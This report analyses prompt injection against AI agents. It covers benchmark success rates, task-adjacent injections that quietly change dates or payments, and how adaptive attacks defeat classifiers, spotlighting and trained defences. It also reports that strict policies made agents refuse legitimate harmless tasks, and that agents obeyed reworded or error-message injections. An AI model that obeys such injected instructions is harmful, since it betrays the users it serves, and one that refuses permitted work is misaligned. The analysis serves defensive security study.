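The older benchmarks are now mainly of historical interest. The InjecAgent paper tested 30 agents using a benchmark of 1,054 cases. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reports that an agent running on GPT-4 fell for roughly one attack in four. AgentDojo followed in 2024 with simulated tasks in banking, travel, Slack and office work. Gong and colleagues ran AgentDojo's original attacks against seven recent models, and none failed in more than 5.9% of cases within three attempts.

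### Results from the developers

The most detailed recent figures come from system cards, which are developers' reports on their tests of new models. Anthropic gives separate figures for each surface, or kind of environment the agent works in. According to VentureBeat, these figures differed widely for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. In a constrained coding environment, prompt injection failed in all 200 attempts, even without extra safeguards. When the model used a computer's graphical interface with extended thinking on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate had reached 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

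Attack success also varied by surface for Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic tested with Shade, an adaptive attack tool from the security firm Gray Swan. In coding with thinking on, 7.03% of single attempts succeeded, and safeguards reduced this to 2.09%. For the browser agent, VentureBeat reports a figure of 31% before safeguards. A company that read only the coding results would badly underestimate the risk of letting the same model browse the web.

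Later models did better. Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy, cites a success rate of 0.41% for adaptive attacks on Claude Fable 5 in coding, from a test with 200 attempts per scenario. It compares this with the 2.09% for Opus 4.8, which was measured with safeguards, so the Fable 5 figure probably was too.

In July, Anthropic reported that no attack had succeeded against Claude Opus 5 as a browser agent in 129 test scenarios. On Gray Swan's more general benchmark for indirect injection, attackers succeeded against Opus 5 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8, according to The Decoder. The rates for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 were 2.6% and 2.8%. Mythos and Fable are the same underlying model with different safeguards, so a gap of a few tenths of a point on this benchmark does not establish that one model resists injection better than another.

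Anthropic has since described Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model so far on an external benchmark for indirect injection, in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, reports that the model performed similarly to Opus 5 or better on every injection test.

OpenAI published figures for GPT-6 Sol on 7 October 2026. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that the model scored 99.99% against direct injection and 97.13% against indirect injection. If these scores are the share of attacks that failed, about one in 10,000 direct injections succeeded, and about one in 35 indirect injections, the kind the email assistant faces.

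The attack success rates of 2.87% for GPT-6 Sol and 2.0% for Opus 5 can't be compared directly, because OpenAI and Gray Swan used different attacks and the 2.0% is for up to 15 attempts. Syed and colleagues point out that results from separate studies are hard to compare because evaluations of agents use different tasks, assumptions about the attacker and reporting practices.

PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* benchmark tests agents on long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio, using attacks based on ones the firm has discovered in the real world. PromptArmor says it is the only known benchmark to record successful attacks on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. The firm has a commercial interest in such a result, but if the claim is right, any other known benchmark that included the model recorded no successful attacks on it, even though it was vulnerable.

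### Injections that stay close to the task

Many tests use injected instructions that have nothing to do with the user's request. For example, an agent summarising a document might encounter text telling it to advertise a product or change a password. A model can learn to recognise the change of subject without learning to ignore all instructions in documents. Gong and colleagues built the NTBench benchmark to test whether this happens.

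In one example, a user asks for a public announcement of a workshop, based on planning notes that list a 10 a.m. start. One injection is an instruction to abandon the announcement and print a single word. Another is an instruction to write the announcement but change the start time to 11 a.m. The second result still looks like what the user wanted, so both the model and the user may fail to detect the change.

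To build the benchmark, Gong and colleagues started with existing tasks, each with a correct answer. A language model then proposed outcomes that resembled the correct answer but were wrong or harmful, and wrote an instruction meant to produce each one. The researchers checked the outcomes with automated tests and human reviewers, then inserted the instructions into documents or tool results. They counted an attack as successful only if the error or harm was absent when the model did the task without an injection.

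They gave every model the same three attempts at each task and compared the results with three attempts at unrelated goals. The table shows the share of cases where at least one of the three attempts worked against an agent. The first figure in each cell is for AgentDojo's tasks and the second is for AgentDyn, a newer set covering shopping, GitHub and daily life.

| Model | Unrelated goal | Wrong result | Harmful result |
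|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.5% / 0.0% | 7.5% / 16.5% | 2.8% / 4.1% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 1.5% / 1.0% | 10.9% / 16.8% | 4.1% / 4.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.3% / 2.1% | 32.4% / 32.0% | 5.7% / 14.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 1.5% / 0.0% | 16.4% / 35.3% | 8.3% / 11.8% |
| GLM-5.3 | 4.4% / 0.0% | 27.6% / 41.0% | 12.8% / 17.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 5.9% / 1.0% | 32.2% / 43.4% | 8.3% / 10.4% |
| Meta-SecAlign-70B | 1.6% / 6.3% | 21.5% / 31.6% | 5.2% / 21.1% |

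Every model did worse when the attacker's goal was close to the task, including Meta-SecAlign-70B, which its developers trained to resist injection. The gap was also large on language tasks such as answering questions from a document, where GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 0.4% of tasks when the attacker's goal was unrelated and on 33.0% when the goal was to get a wrong answer. An automated judge decided whether these attacks had worked, and it agreed with human experts on 91% to 93% of the cases they checked. The judge's mistakes could make small differences between models unreliable, but they cannot explain a gap that large.

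The test favoured the attacker in some ways. The model that wrote the injections knew the user's request and the correct answer, while a stranger emailing the assistant would have to guess what the employee will ask. The researchers also set the tested models' reasoning to low or switched it off where they could, and added no safeguards like those vendors build into products. But the test favoured the defender in other ways, because the attacker did not adapt the attacks to particular models and had only three attempts.

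The results are also less alarming for data theft than the column of wrong results might suggest, because a wrong start time doesn't help an attacker who wants the price list. Gong and colleagues leave open whether staying close to the task would help an attacker with one particular objective. The rates for harmful results are a better guide to serious damage, although some of those harms are small. In one case, the attacker raises a recurring payment from 50.0 to 51.0.

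A company can also lose money through small changes to an assistant's summaries. A supplier's email might make the assistant state a later payment deadline or a higher price, and the employee would have no reason to check. A test that checked only for stolen files would count this as a successful defence.

### Shipped agents and real attackers

System cards describe models in settings their developers chose. Companies then add their own tools and instructions, which can make an agent easier to attack. Tech Times' *AI Agents Fail Security Test* (2026) reports on AIRQ, a review of 100 production agents in the second quarter of 2026. Only 11% could withstand a single hostile document, and the agents that write code or operate computers were the most exposed.

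AIRQ's figure is compatible with success rates of 2% because it counts agents rather than attacks. An agent that resists 98% of hostile documents can still fail against the next one. The result also depends on how the reviewers chose the document and what they counted as survival. It is a reason to test the finished agent separately from the model, but it does not measure the chance that a particular message will succeed.

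Criminals have started to try injection outside the laboratory. In March 2026 the internet company Cloudflare found scripts on its own platform with hidden instructions meant to influence how its AI-based detection systems judged the code (Cloudflare, *Adversarial deception*, 2026). In July the security firm Zscaler reported websites with hidden text meant to push AI agents into making cryptocurrency payments (Mascellino, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, 2026). Researchers at Palo Alto Networks have also observed web-based injection in real use (Unit 42, *Fooling AI Agents*).

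Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reports that criminals are developing tools for indirect injection against AI agents. Such tools could let people with little technical skill attempt these attacks. Their existence is evidence of intent but not of success, since criminals also advertise tools that don't work.

None of this shows how much anyone has lost. A website with hidden payment instructions proves that somebody attempted a theft. To confirm a loss, an investigator would need evidence that an agent made a payment because of those instructions, or that data reached the attacker. Cross cites an IBM estimate of $5.89 million for the average breach caused by prompt injection, but that average does not show how many breaches there were.

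Confirmed losses also probably lag behind actual ones, because a successful injection can leave little trace. The shortage of confirmed cases is therefore some evidence against widespread, obvious theft, but much weaker evidence against quiet theft from particular companies.

### What 1,000 failed attacks prove

The company's test ended with no successes in 1,000 attempts. To see what follows from that, start with the opposite problem, in which the success rate is known. Let *p* be the probability that a single attempt succeeds. If the attempts are independent, meaning that the outcome of one has no bearing on the next, all *n* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

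1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If each malicious message has a 0.1% chance of success, an attacker who sends 1,000 of them has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The table shows this chance for other success rates and numbers of attempts.

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
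| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |

An email costs almost nothing to send, so the columns on the right are realistic for a persistent attacker. Even a defence that stops 99.9% of messages is more likely than not to fail at least once in 1,000 attempts.

The company does not know *p*. It knows only that 1,000 attempts failed, which is consistent with a rate of zero but also with a low rate and some luck. Statisticians deal with this by calculating an upper bound. They look for the rate at which a completely clean test would happen only 5% of the time:

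(1 − *p*)^1,000 = 0.05

The solution is about 0.3%. A higher true rate would make a clean test even less likely, so 0.3% is called the 95% upper bound. Dividing three by the number of tests approximates this bound.

Now suppose the true success rate is 0.3%, the highest that the test leaves reasonably open. By the same equation, the chance that the next 1,000 attempts all fail is only 5%. A test in which 1,000 attempts failed therefore cannot rule out a 95% chance that at least one of the next 1,000 will succeed.

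This is a worst case, and the company's best guess should be lower. Someone who considered every success rate from 0 to 100% equally likely before the test would now put the chance of at least one success in the next 1,000 attempts at about 50%. Good evidence from system cards that the rate is low would reduce that estimate. Even so, the test alone provides little support for a claim that the success rate is zero.

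The same calculation applies to the 129 browser scenarios in which nobody broke Opus 5. If those scenarios were a random sample of the situations that browser agents encounter, the 95% upper bound on the share of vulnerable situations would be 2.3%, or about one in 43. Anthropic's result is a large improvement on those of earlier models, but it doesn't rule out vulnerabilities at that rate.

A company that interprets zero tolerance as negligible risk could use the formula to set a target. If it expects 10,000 hostile messages a year and accepts at most a 5% chance that at least one of them succeeds, the success rate per message would have to be below about one in 195,000. To demonstrate that with 95% confidence, testers would have to send about 584,000 messages without any success.

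### Where the arithmetic misleads

These calculations assume that attempts are independent, and real attempts are not. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from a Gray Swan benchmark that make the difference visible. A single very strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time. The formula then predicts the success rates for more attempts, which can be compared with the measured ones:

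| Attempts | Predicted if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 99% | 63% |

The measured rate rises more slowly because some situations are much easier to attack than others. In an extreme case, attacks always succeed in one situation out of 20 and never in the other 19. The average success rate is then 5% whether the attacker tries once or 100 times. If each attempt had a 5% chance in every situation, at least one of 100 attempts would almost always succeed.

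This is good news for a company only if its assistant is among the resistant cases, because the first message may work against a vulnerable one. A low average over other people's scenarios does not show which group the assistant belongs to, so the company has to test its own assistant with its own tools and typical requests.

A test of 1,000 attempts also provides less evidence if many of them are nearly the same. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports on research suggesting that a large collection of successful attacks may be one attack repeated many times. Training on more of these attacks even left agents easier to hijack. Failed attacks can be repetitive too. Suppose the company's 1,000 messages are 20 basic ideas, each worded 50 ways, and the wording makes no difference. The test then contains only 20 independent attempts, and the upper bound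 rises from 0.3% to about 14%.

Criminals look for the attacks that a defence handles worst, rather than picking at random from the testers' collection, so their success rate can be far above a test's upper bound. The percentages that Gong and colleagues report for GPT-5.6 Sol on coding tasks imply 99 tasks with three attempts at each. All 297 injections with an unrelated goal failed, so the formula gives an upper bound of 1.0% for that kind of attack. But when the goal was a wrong answer, 35.4% of single attempts succeeded.

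An attacker can also practise in private. If the company rents its assistant from a vendor, he can subscribe to the same product, set up an imitation mailbox and revise his message until it works. The company then sees only the finished version, which might be the one hostile message in its logs that year but could be far more likely to succeed than any test average would suggest. A customised assistant with unusual tools is harder to imitate, although the underlying model is usually available to anyone who pays.

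Once an attack works, the attacker can send it to every company that uses the same product. The number of attempts that matters to the vendor is therefore the total by all attackers against all its customers. But reuse also makes an attack easier to catch, because the vendor is more likely to notice a message that reaches thousands of mailboxes, and a filter can recognise a known message more easily than a new one. A criminal who wants one company's price list therefore has good reason to use his message sparingly.

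Finally, a test result applies only to the system that was tested. A new tool, a rewritten instruction or a different model can change how the assistant responds to the same message. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, Fable 5.1 in September and Fable 5.2 on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Clean tests of an older model can't establish that a newer one resists injection better, though it may well do so. A company that kept its assistant on the latest version of Fable would have changed models twice in five months, and its testers would have had to start again on their 584,000 messages each time.

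## Why do training and filtering leave a gap?

A supplier can train the email assistant's model to ignore instructions in incoming mail and add warnings and filters around the model. These measures all depend on recognizing malicious instructions in text that the attacker writes. They stop many attacks, but an attacker who can keep revising his message often finds a version that gets past them.

### Ranking instructions by source

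*The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), a paper from OpenAI, compares a language model to an operating system that runs every instruction with full privileges. It proposes training the model to rank the sources of its instructions and follow the higher-ranked source when two instructions conflict. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the first version trained GPT-3.5 on artificial examples of such conflicts. OpenAI now ranks system messages from the model's provider first, followed by the developer's instructions, the user's requests, and the results of tools. The assistant receives a stranger's email as the result of a tool, so the email has the lowest rank.

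Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define the ranking mathematically. Let *B* be the set of acceptable responses, which at first contains every possible response. The model goes through the messages from the highest rank to the lowest. If *C* is the set of responses that would satisfy the next message, the rule is:

new *B* = *B* ∩ *C* if the two sets overlap; otherwise *B* stays the same

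An email that contradicts the employee's request therefore has no effect, but an email can also ask for something extra. The formula alone does not exclude a response that summarises the inbox and also sends out the price list, because that response would satisfy both the employee and the stranger. Either the developer has to forbid such actions in advance, or the model has to infer that the employee would not want them. This may be one reason injections close to the user's task succeed more often than unrelated ones.

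Guo and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-5-Mini on simple exercises that each contain a high-ranking instruction, such as never to reveal a certain PIN, and a blank space for a lower-ranking message. A second model fills the space with an attack and revises it based on GPT-5-Mini's responses. A short program then checks whether GPT-5-Mini obeyed the high-ranking instruction and rewards it if so. Some exercises contain harmless requests that look forbidden, because a model could otherwise earn rewards by refusing everything. Without these exercises, the model's average helpfulness score in safety tests was 0.61 instead of 0.77.

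The training helped considerably. In a contest, 127 paid testers, who could revise their attacks, succeeded in 36.2% of their assignments against the original model and 11.7% against the trained one. The rate fell to 7.1% when the trained model also checked its own answers for violations. But when the researchers then trained an attacking model against the improved GPT-5-Mini, the attacker's success rate started low and gradually climbed.

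The ranking also depends on every piece of text carrying the right label. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, note that only markers in the model's context window separate the user's words from a tool's output. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that training gives more influence to any text with a privileged label. If an attacker can pass his text off as a system message, the training makes the model more likely to follow it.

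OpenAI has since trained attackers and defenders together. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacking model that earns rewards for successful injections, while the models it attacks earn rewards for resisting them and completing their original tasks. As the defenders improve, the attacker has to find new methods. OpenAI used GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6, its most resistant model at the time, but Wallace and colleagues still describe robustness as "far from solved".

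GPT-Red's goals in training included stealing data, running untrusted code and deleting files. GPT-5.6 Sol may have had less practice resisting requests for a plausible wrong answer, which often worked in Gong and colleagues' tests.

### Training on examples of injection

StruQ and SecAlign teach a model to follow the prompt and ignore any instruction in the accompanying data. StruQ puts the prompt and data in separate, marked fields and trains the model on examples in which the data contains an injected instruction and the correct answer responds only to the prompt.

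SecAlign uses preference training. For each injected example, it pairs an answer that does the user's task with one that obeys the injection, and trains the model to make the first more likely and the second less likely. Meta SecAlign is a version of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B given this kind of training.

Training and filtering both depend on a model generalising from the attacks in its training data to attacks it has never seen. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) finds that training on example attacks remains brittle when the examples cover too few of the strategies an attacker might use.

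### Marking, warning and filtering

A company that rents a model usually can't retrain it, but it can change what the model reads. With spotlighting, the company marks the boundary between trusted and outside text, for example with special characters, and instructs the model to treat the outside text as data. With prompt sandwiching, it repeats the user's request after the outside text, in case the model is no longer following it. The company can also warn the model in the system prompt that outside text may contain harmful instructions. These measures need no training data, but they work only if the model follows the company's added instructions more reliably than the attacker's.

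A classifier is a separate program that labels text as safe or unsafe, usually before the main model acts on it. Developers typically build one by training a small language model on harmless prompts and known attacks. It therefore learns what past attacks looked like, and its developers hope new ones will look similar.

### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, tested twelve published defences with attacks adapted to each one. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, often after testing against a fixed list of attacks. The adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. The researchers used automated methods that proposed an injection, observed the result and tried again. They also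 ran a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

The table shows their results for seven of the defences on an agent running Gemini 2.5 Pro, in 80 scenarios from the AgentDojo benchmark. The fixed attack comes with AgentDojo. The adaptive attack is an automated search that could query the agent up to 800 times per scenario. Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor are classifiers. MELON runs the agent a second time with a different request and raises an alarm if the agent makes the same tool call again, since the call then probably came from the outside text.

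| Defence | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack | Median queries to succeed | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 | 75% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 14 | 73% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |

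A company that tested PIGuard or MELON with only the fixed attack would have recorded a perfect result. PIGuard was the strongest of the seven defenses against adaptive attacks, but it also cut the agent's completion rate on ordinary tasks from 74% to 39%. Spotlighting and sandwiching had almost no effect on task completion but provided almost no protection.

Training did no better. Meta SecAlign's developers had reported a 2% success rate for AgentDojo's fixed attacks, but the adaptive search reached 96%. Meta SecAlign is based on Llama 3.3 70B, so comparing the two gives a rough idea of what the training achieved. In Nasr and colleagues' own tests, the fixed attack succeeded 35% of the time against Llama and 5% against Meta SecAlign. Adaptive attacks succeeded 100% of the time against Llama and 96% against Meta SecAlign, so the training rarely stopped them, though it raised the median number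 of queries from 14 to 37.

Adaptive attacks succeeded against StruQ in every case tested. They also bypassed Data Sentinel every time, although its developers had reported that it missed almost no attacks. Data Sentinel checks whether a model can still repeat a secret word after reading the suspicious text. The last two defences, RPO and Circuit Breakers, mainly address jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to obtain forbidden content. Attacks succeeded 98% of the time against RPO and 100% of the time against Circuit Breakers.

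Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers generous conditions. The automated search could see how confident a classifier was that a message was unsafe, which a stranger emailing the assistant would not normally learn. The contestants could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls, although nobody told them which defence they faced. The researchers chose these conditions to test whether each defence could withstand a strong attacker, so the figures do not predict how often an ordinary criminal would succeed.

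The result was unsurprising, however, because Zhan and colleagues had already bypassed each of the eight defences they tested more than half the time, according to *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026).

### Why filters miss attacks that the model follows

A filter has to read everything the assistant reads without slowing it down much, so suppliers tend to use a smaller and less capable model. Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* (2026) explains that an attacker can exploit this difference by hiding an instruction in a puzzle or role-play that the main model can decode but the filter cannot. The main model's wider knowledge of languages and formats makes it useful, but also gives the attacker more ways to write something that only the main model will understand.

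A filter as capable as the main model would remove that advantage but make every request slower and more expensive. It would also still be a language model reading an attacker's text, and Red Hat asks why someone who can trick one model could not trick another.

Filters also lack context. Many of the injections that got past the classifiers in Nasr and colleagues' tests neither looked harmful nor openly tried to override the user. Suppose a message to the email assistant says that accounts must receive a copy of every revised quotation. The wording alone doesn't show whether this is a genuine office rule or an attempt to steal prices. A classifier strict enough to block it would also block many genuine messages.

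Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) show in *CARI* that the location of malicious text strongly affects whether a coding agent obeys it. They tested the same text in three places. GPT-5.4-mini carried out the attacker's instruction 8.9% of the time when the text was in a document, 35.6% when it was in a log file, and 93.3% when it arrived as an error message in response to something the agent had just done. A filter that looked only at the wording would give the same verdict in all three cases.

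Blocking known phrases is even weaker, because it misses reworded attacks and also stops honest messages that contain the same phrases. For example, a filter that blocks messages telling the reader to ignore what came before would also block a customer's message saying "please ignore my previous email".

Fu and colleagues tested how rewording an attack affected two commercial coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. Both had completely resisted an attack that asked them to loosen the permissions on a set of files. When the researchers replaced the explicit command with a more general description of the same change, the attack succeeded 46.7% of the time against Codex and 40.0% against Claude Code. The requested change was the same, so both agents had apparently been reacting at least partly to the wording.

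### Tests and new defences in 2026

Later tests have mostly confirmed the gap between fixed and adaptive attacks, though its size varies. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* compares the most successful fixed attack with the most successful adaptive attack on each of several defences. With the small open model Qwen3-4B, the average success rate was 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. With Llama 3.1 8B, the gap was 11.5 percentage points.

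In *Your Agent is More Brittle Than You Think*, Zhu, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested six defences on small open models in 576 simulated banking scenarios: a warning, spotlighting, sandwiching, a keyword filter, paraphrasing and a language model acting as judge. Attacks hijacked an agent running Qwen3-14B 81.9% of the time without a defence, and between 83.0% and 88.7% of the time with one. None of the defences helped, though some of the increases may be due to chance. Larger commercial models may respond better to these defences.

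The same researchers had more success with a detector that reads the model's internal activity instead of the text. They trained a simple statistical classifier on the difference between hijacked and normal runs. For Qwen3-14B, it caught 97.1% of hijacked runs while raising false alarms on 5% of normal ones. At that false alarm rate, the email assistant would stop about five messages a day if it handled 100 harmless ones. Zhu and colleagues did not test the detector against attackers trying to evade it, so its resistance to them is unknown, as was true of the twelve defences before Nasr and colleagues tested them.

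*RAISED* (2026), which introduces a new training method, is more careful and claims robustness only against fixed attacks. The paper also tried an adaptive attack tool, but for most combinations of model and defence, the tool never came close enough to success to learn anything. The paper does not report this as a good result, because "a failed optimization run is not evidence of adaptive robustness".

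The defences that have held up best do not leave the decision to the model. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes more than 20,000 adaptive attempts to make a model reveal secrets, across nine configurations. Every configuration that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only defence that held was ordinary code that checked each answer before the user saw it, which let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. But the testers had planted the secrets, so they knew what the code should look for. A price list that the assistant had reworded or translated would be harder to recognise.

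Progent, which restricts an agent's tools through permissions outside the model, also did well. According to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026), its developers reported that their own adaptive attacks succeeded roughly 0.5% to 4.2% of the time.

### What a strict policy costs

If a general warning is too weak, a company can write a stricter one that lists what the agent must never do. Fu and colleagues tested both on coding agents. In their study, an attacker controls one part of a software project and puts malicious instructions in its error messages, which another developer's agent has to read to do its job. Without any warning, the attacks succeeded 98.0% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 84.7% on GPT-5.4-mini.

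The general warning told the agent that error messages and other tool output might contain unsafe instructions. The strict policy prohibited specific kinds of action, including reading keys, sending data out, changing permissions and deleting records. The researchers paired each of ten attacks with a similar but harmless task. For example, one attack told the agent to install an untrusted software package, and the harmless version asked for a package the project needed. They ran each attack and each harmless task 15 times per model and policy, so every percentage in the table comes from 150 trials.

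| Model | Instruction | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | General warning | 94.7% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Strict policy | 6.0% | 60.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | General warning | 66.0% | 88.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Strict policy | 11.3% | 20.7% |

Under the strict policy, GPT-5.4-mini failed about four out of five harmless tasks and still carried out about one in nine attacks. Sonnet 4.5 kept more of its usefulness, but neither model would add a legitimate access key for the project's own deployment system, because the policy prohibited that action no matter who asked.

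The policy worked perfectly against one attack, which tried to trap the agent in a loop of 100 attempts. Both models refused to loop and still completed the harmless version, which required a single attempt. A rule can separate an attack from a legitimate request when the attack involves something honest users never need. The email assistant's case is harder because a salesperson might ask it to send a price list to an outside address.

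The success rates under the strict policy may also be too optimistic, because Fu and colleagues wrote the policy knowing the ten attacks and did not revise the attacks to get around it.

### Raising the attacker's cost

Suppliers can reply that an imperfect defence is still worth having. Nasr and colleagues themselves recommend classifiers, which block some unsophisticated attacks, as a limited part of a broader defence. In Guo and colleagues' contest, training cut the success rate per attempt from 1.5% to 0.4%, and although testers made more attempts per assignment, they still succeeded less often. A criminal who sends the same crude message to thousands of companies may never get past a model trained this way.

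Attackers also can't always refine their injections on a cheaper model. Hofer and colleagues found that injections developed on small open models did not work on GPT-5. An attacker who wants to refine his message therefore needs access to the target model, which costs money and gives the supplier a chance to notice him. This is an obstacle, but a modest one if he can subscribe to the same assistant.

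Newer models are much harder to attack. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) tested several models at Google DeepMind with a team of 16 AI agents. The team could make up to 320 attempts in each of 100 scenarios. Gemini 3.6 Flash withstood the attack in one scenario and Gemini 4 Argon in 66. The researchers switched off Google's external filters. The injected text also asked for harmless but unrelated actions, which a model has less reason to refuse than a theft. A finished product might therefore do better against a real criminal.

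But the attackers improve along with the models. The 16 agents in that test ran on Gemini 4 Argon, the same model they were attacking, and broke 13 of the 100 scenarios within the first 150 attempts. When Kurakin and colleagues ran the agents on older Gemini Flash models instead, the agents broke none. A company that had tested its assistant with one of those older models would have recorded a perfect score but learned nothing about whether the assistant could resist an attacker with access to the newer one.

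## Is complete mitigation impossible, or only unsolved?

Gemini 4 Argon resisted Kurakin and colleagues' attacking agents far more often than Gemini 3.6 Flash did. If models keep improving at that rate, a model may soon resist them in every scenario. A company with a zero-tolerance rule would then need to know whether injection no longer worked on that model or nobody had yet found a message that did. Several researchers argue that some attacks will always succeed. Their arguments rest on different assumptions, some of which don't hold for agents that a company could build today.

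### The comparison with SQL injection

Like prompt injection, SQL injection begins with outside text that a system treats as a command, and it has a complete fix. David C wrote his December 2025 post because many security professionals he spoke to assumed prompt injection was conceptually similar to SQL injection.

The fix is the parameterised query. The developer writes a database command with a placeholder for the outsider's text and passes the text to the database separately. A prompt has no such placeholder:

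| | Parameterised query | Prompt |
|---|---|---|
| The developer writes | `SELECT price FROM products WHERE name = ?` | `Summarise this email:` |
| The outsider supplies | A product name | An email |
| The system receives | A command and a separate value | One sequence of tokens |
| The outsider's text can serve as | A value to look up | Anything the model makes of it |

If a customer types a database command into the product search, the database looks for a product with that name and finds none. No wording of the command can change this, so the developer doesn't have to anticipate attacks. The email assistant's developer can put markers around the stranger's message, but the markers are tokens too, and the model has only learned to give them some weight. David C describes detection, training and marking as attempts to overlay a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that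 lacks it. He advises organisations that cannot tolerate the remaining risk to consider whether a language model suits the task.

SQL injection has a complete fix, the parameterised query, but it took years to spread. SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, and The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away* links them to breaches at Sony Pictures, LinkedIn and the Indian government. David C fears a similar wave of breaches from AI applications, whose developers have no equivalent fix.

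### Looking for the boundary inside a model

A model might still have learned a reliable boundary that its design does not impose. To look for one, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, 2026) wrapped identical passages of web text in different role labels, such as those for user messages and tool output. They then trained a simple classifier to identify the label from the model's internal activity. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the labels' effects on that activity.

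The researchers then applied the classifier to a conversation about gardening in gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model. With correct labels, the classifier gave the model's own reasoning an 85% probability of being reasoning. The probability was still 85% when the researchers relabelled the whole conversation as the user's words. The model apparently judged who was speaking mainly by style, which an attacker controls. Across 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where confusion about the speaker was lowest to 70% where it was highest.

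Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, argue that training cannot fully repair this. A model turns each token into a list of numbers, its embedding, and the word "send" has the same embedding in the employee's request and in the stranger's email. Suppose an observer sees only the model's internal representation of some text and has to guess whether the source was trusted, with both answers equally likely. The lowest achievable error rate is:

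½ × (1 − *TV*)

*TV*, the total variation distance, is 0 if trusted and untrusted text have identical representations and 1 if their representations never overlap. Any overlap makes some errors unavoidable.

The embeddings of instructions and data certainly overlap, because the two share a vocabulary. Later layers combine each word with its context, and Pant and colleagues assume, but don't prove, that the overlap persists there. The overlap could also be very small. With a *TV* of 0.999, the observer would be wrong 0.05% of the time. The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee but not a very low failure rate. It also doesn't cover models that process trusted and untrusted text separately, or systems in which something outside the model authorises tool calls.

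### When the request might be genuine

Some attacks would still work even if an agent could perfectly separate instructions from data. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) describes an email that asks for a travel refund and mentions that the department head has approved it. The assistant has to decide whether the approval is real. If it disregards everything in the email, it stops a fraudster but also ignores a genuine approval.

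Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian analyse such cases with contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy. The theory judges a flow of information by whether it follows the norms of its setting, so a patient's diagnosis may properly go to a specialist but not to an employer. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian extend it from disclosures to an agent's actions. Each norm has five parameters, which could apply to the refund as follows:

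| Parameter | Question | The travel refund |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Who made the request? | The traveller, or someone posing as him |
| Receiver | Who gets the result? | The holder of the bank account |
| Subject | Whose data or interests does it affect? | The traveller and the company |
| Information type | What data or action does it involve? | A payment |
| Transmission principle | What authorises it? | The department head's approval, if she gave it |

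On this view, a prompt injection is a breach of contextual integrity. The attacker supplies a false value for one of the parameters, and the action would be appropriate if that value were true. The attacker can also influence the agent's judgement without falsifying any parameter, for example by writing that an important client has been waiting since Monday and the company may lose the account. If this were true, confirming the client's meeting would be helpful.

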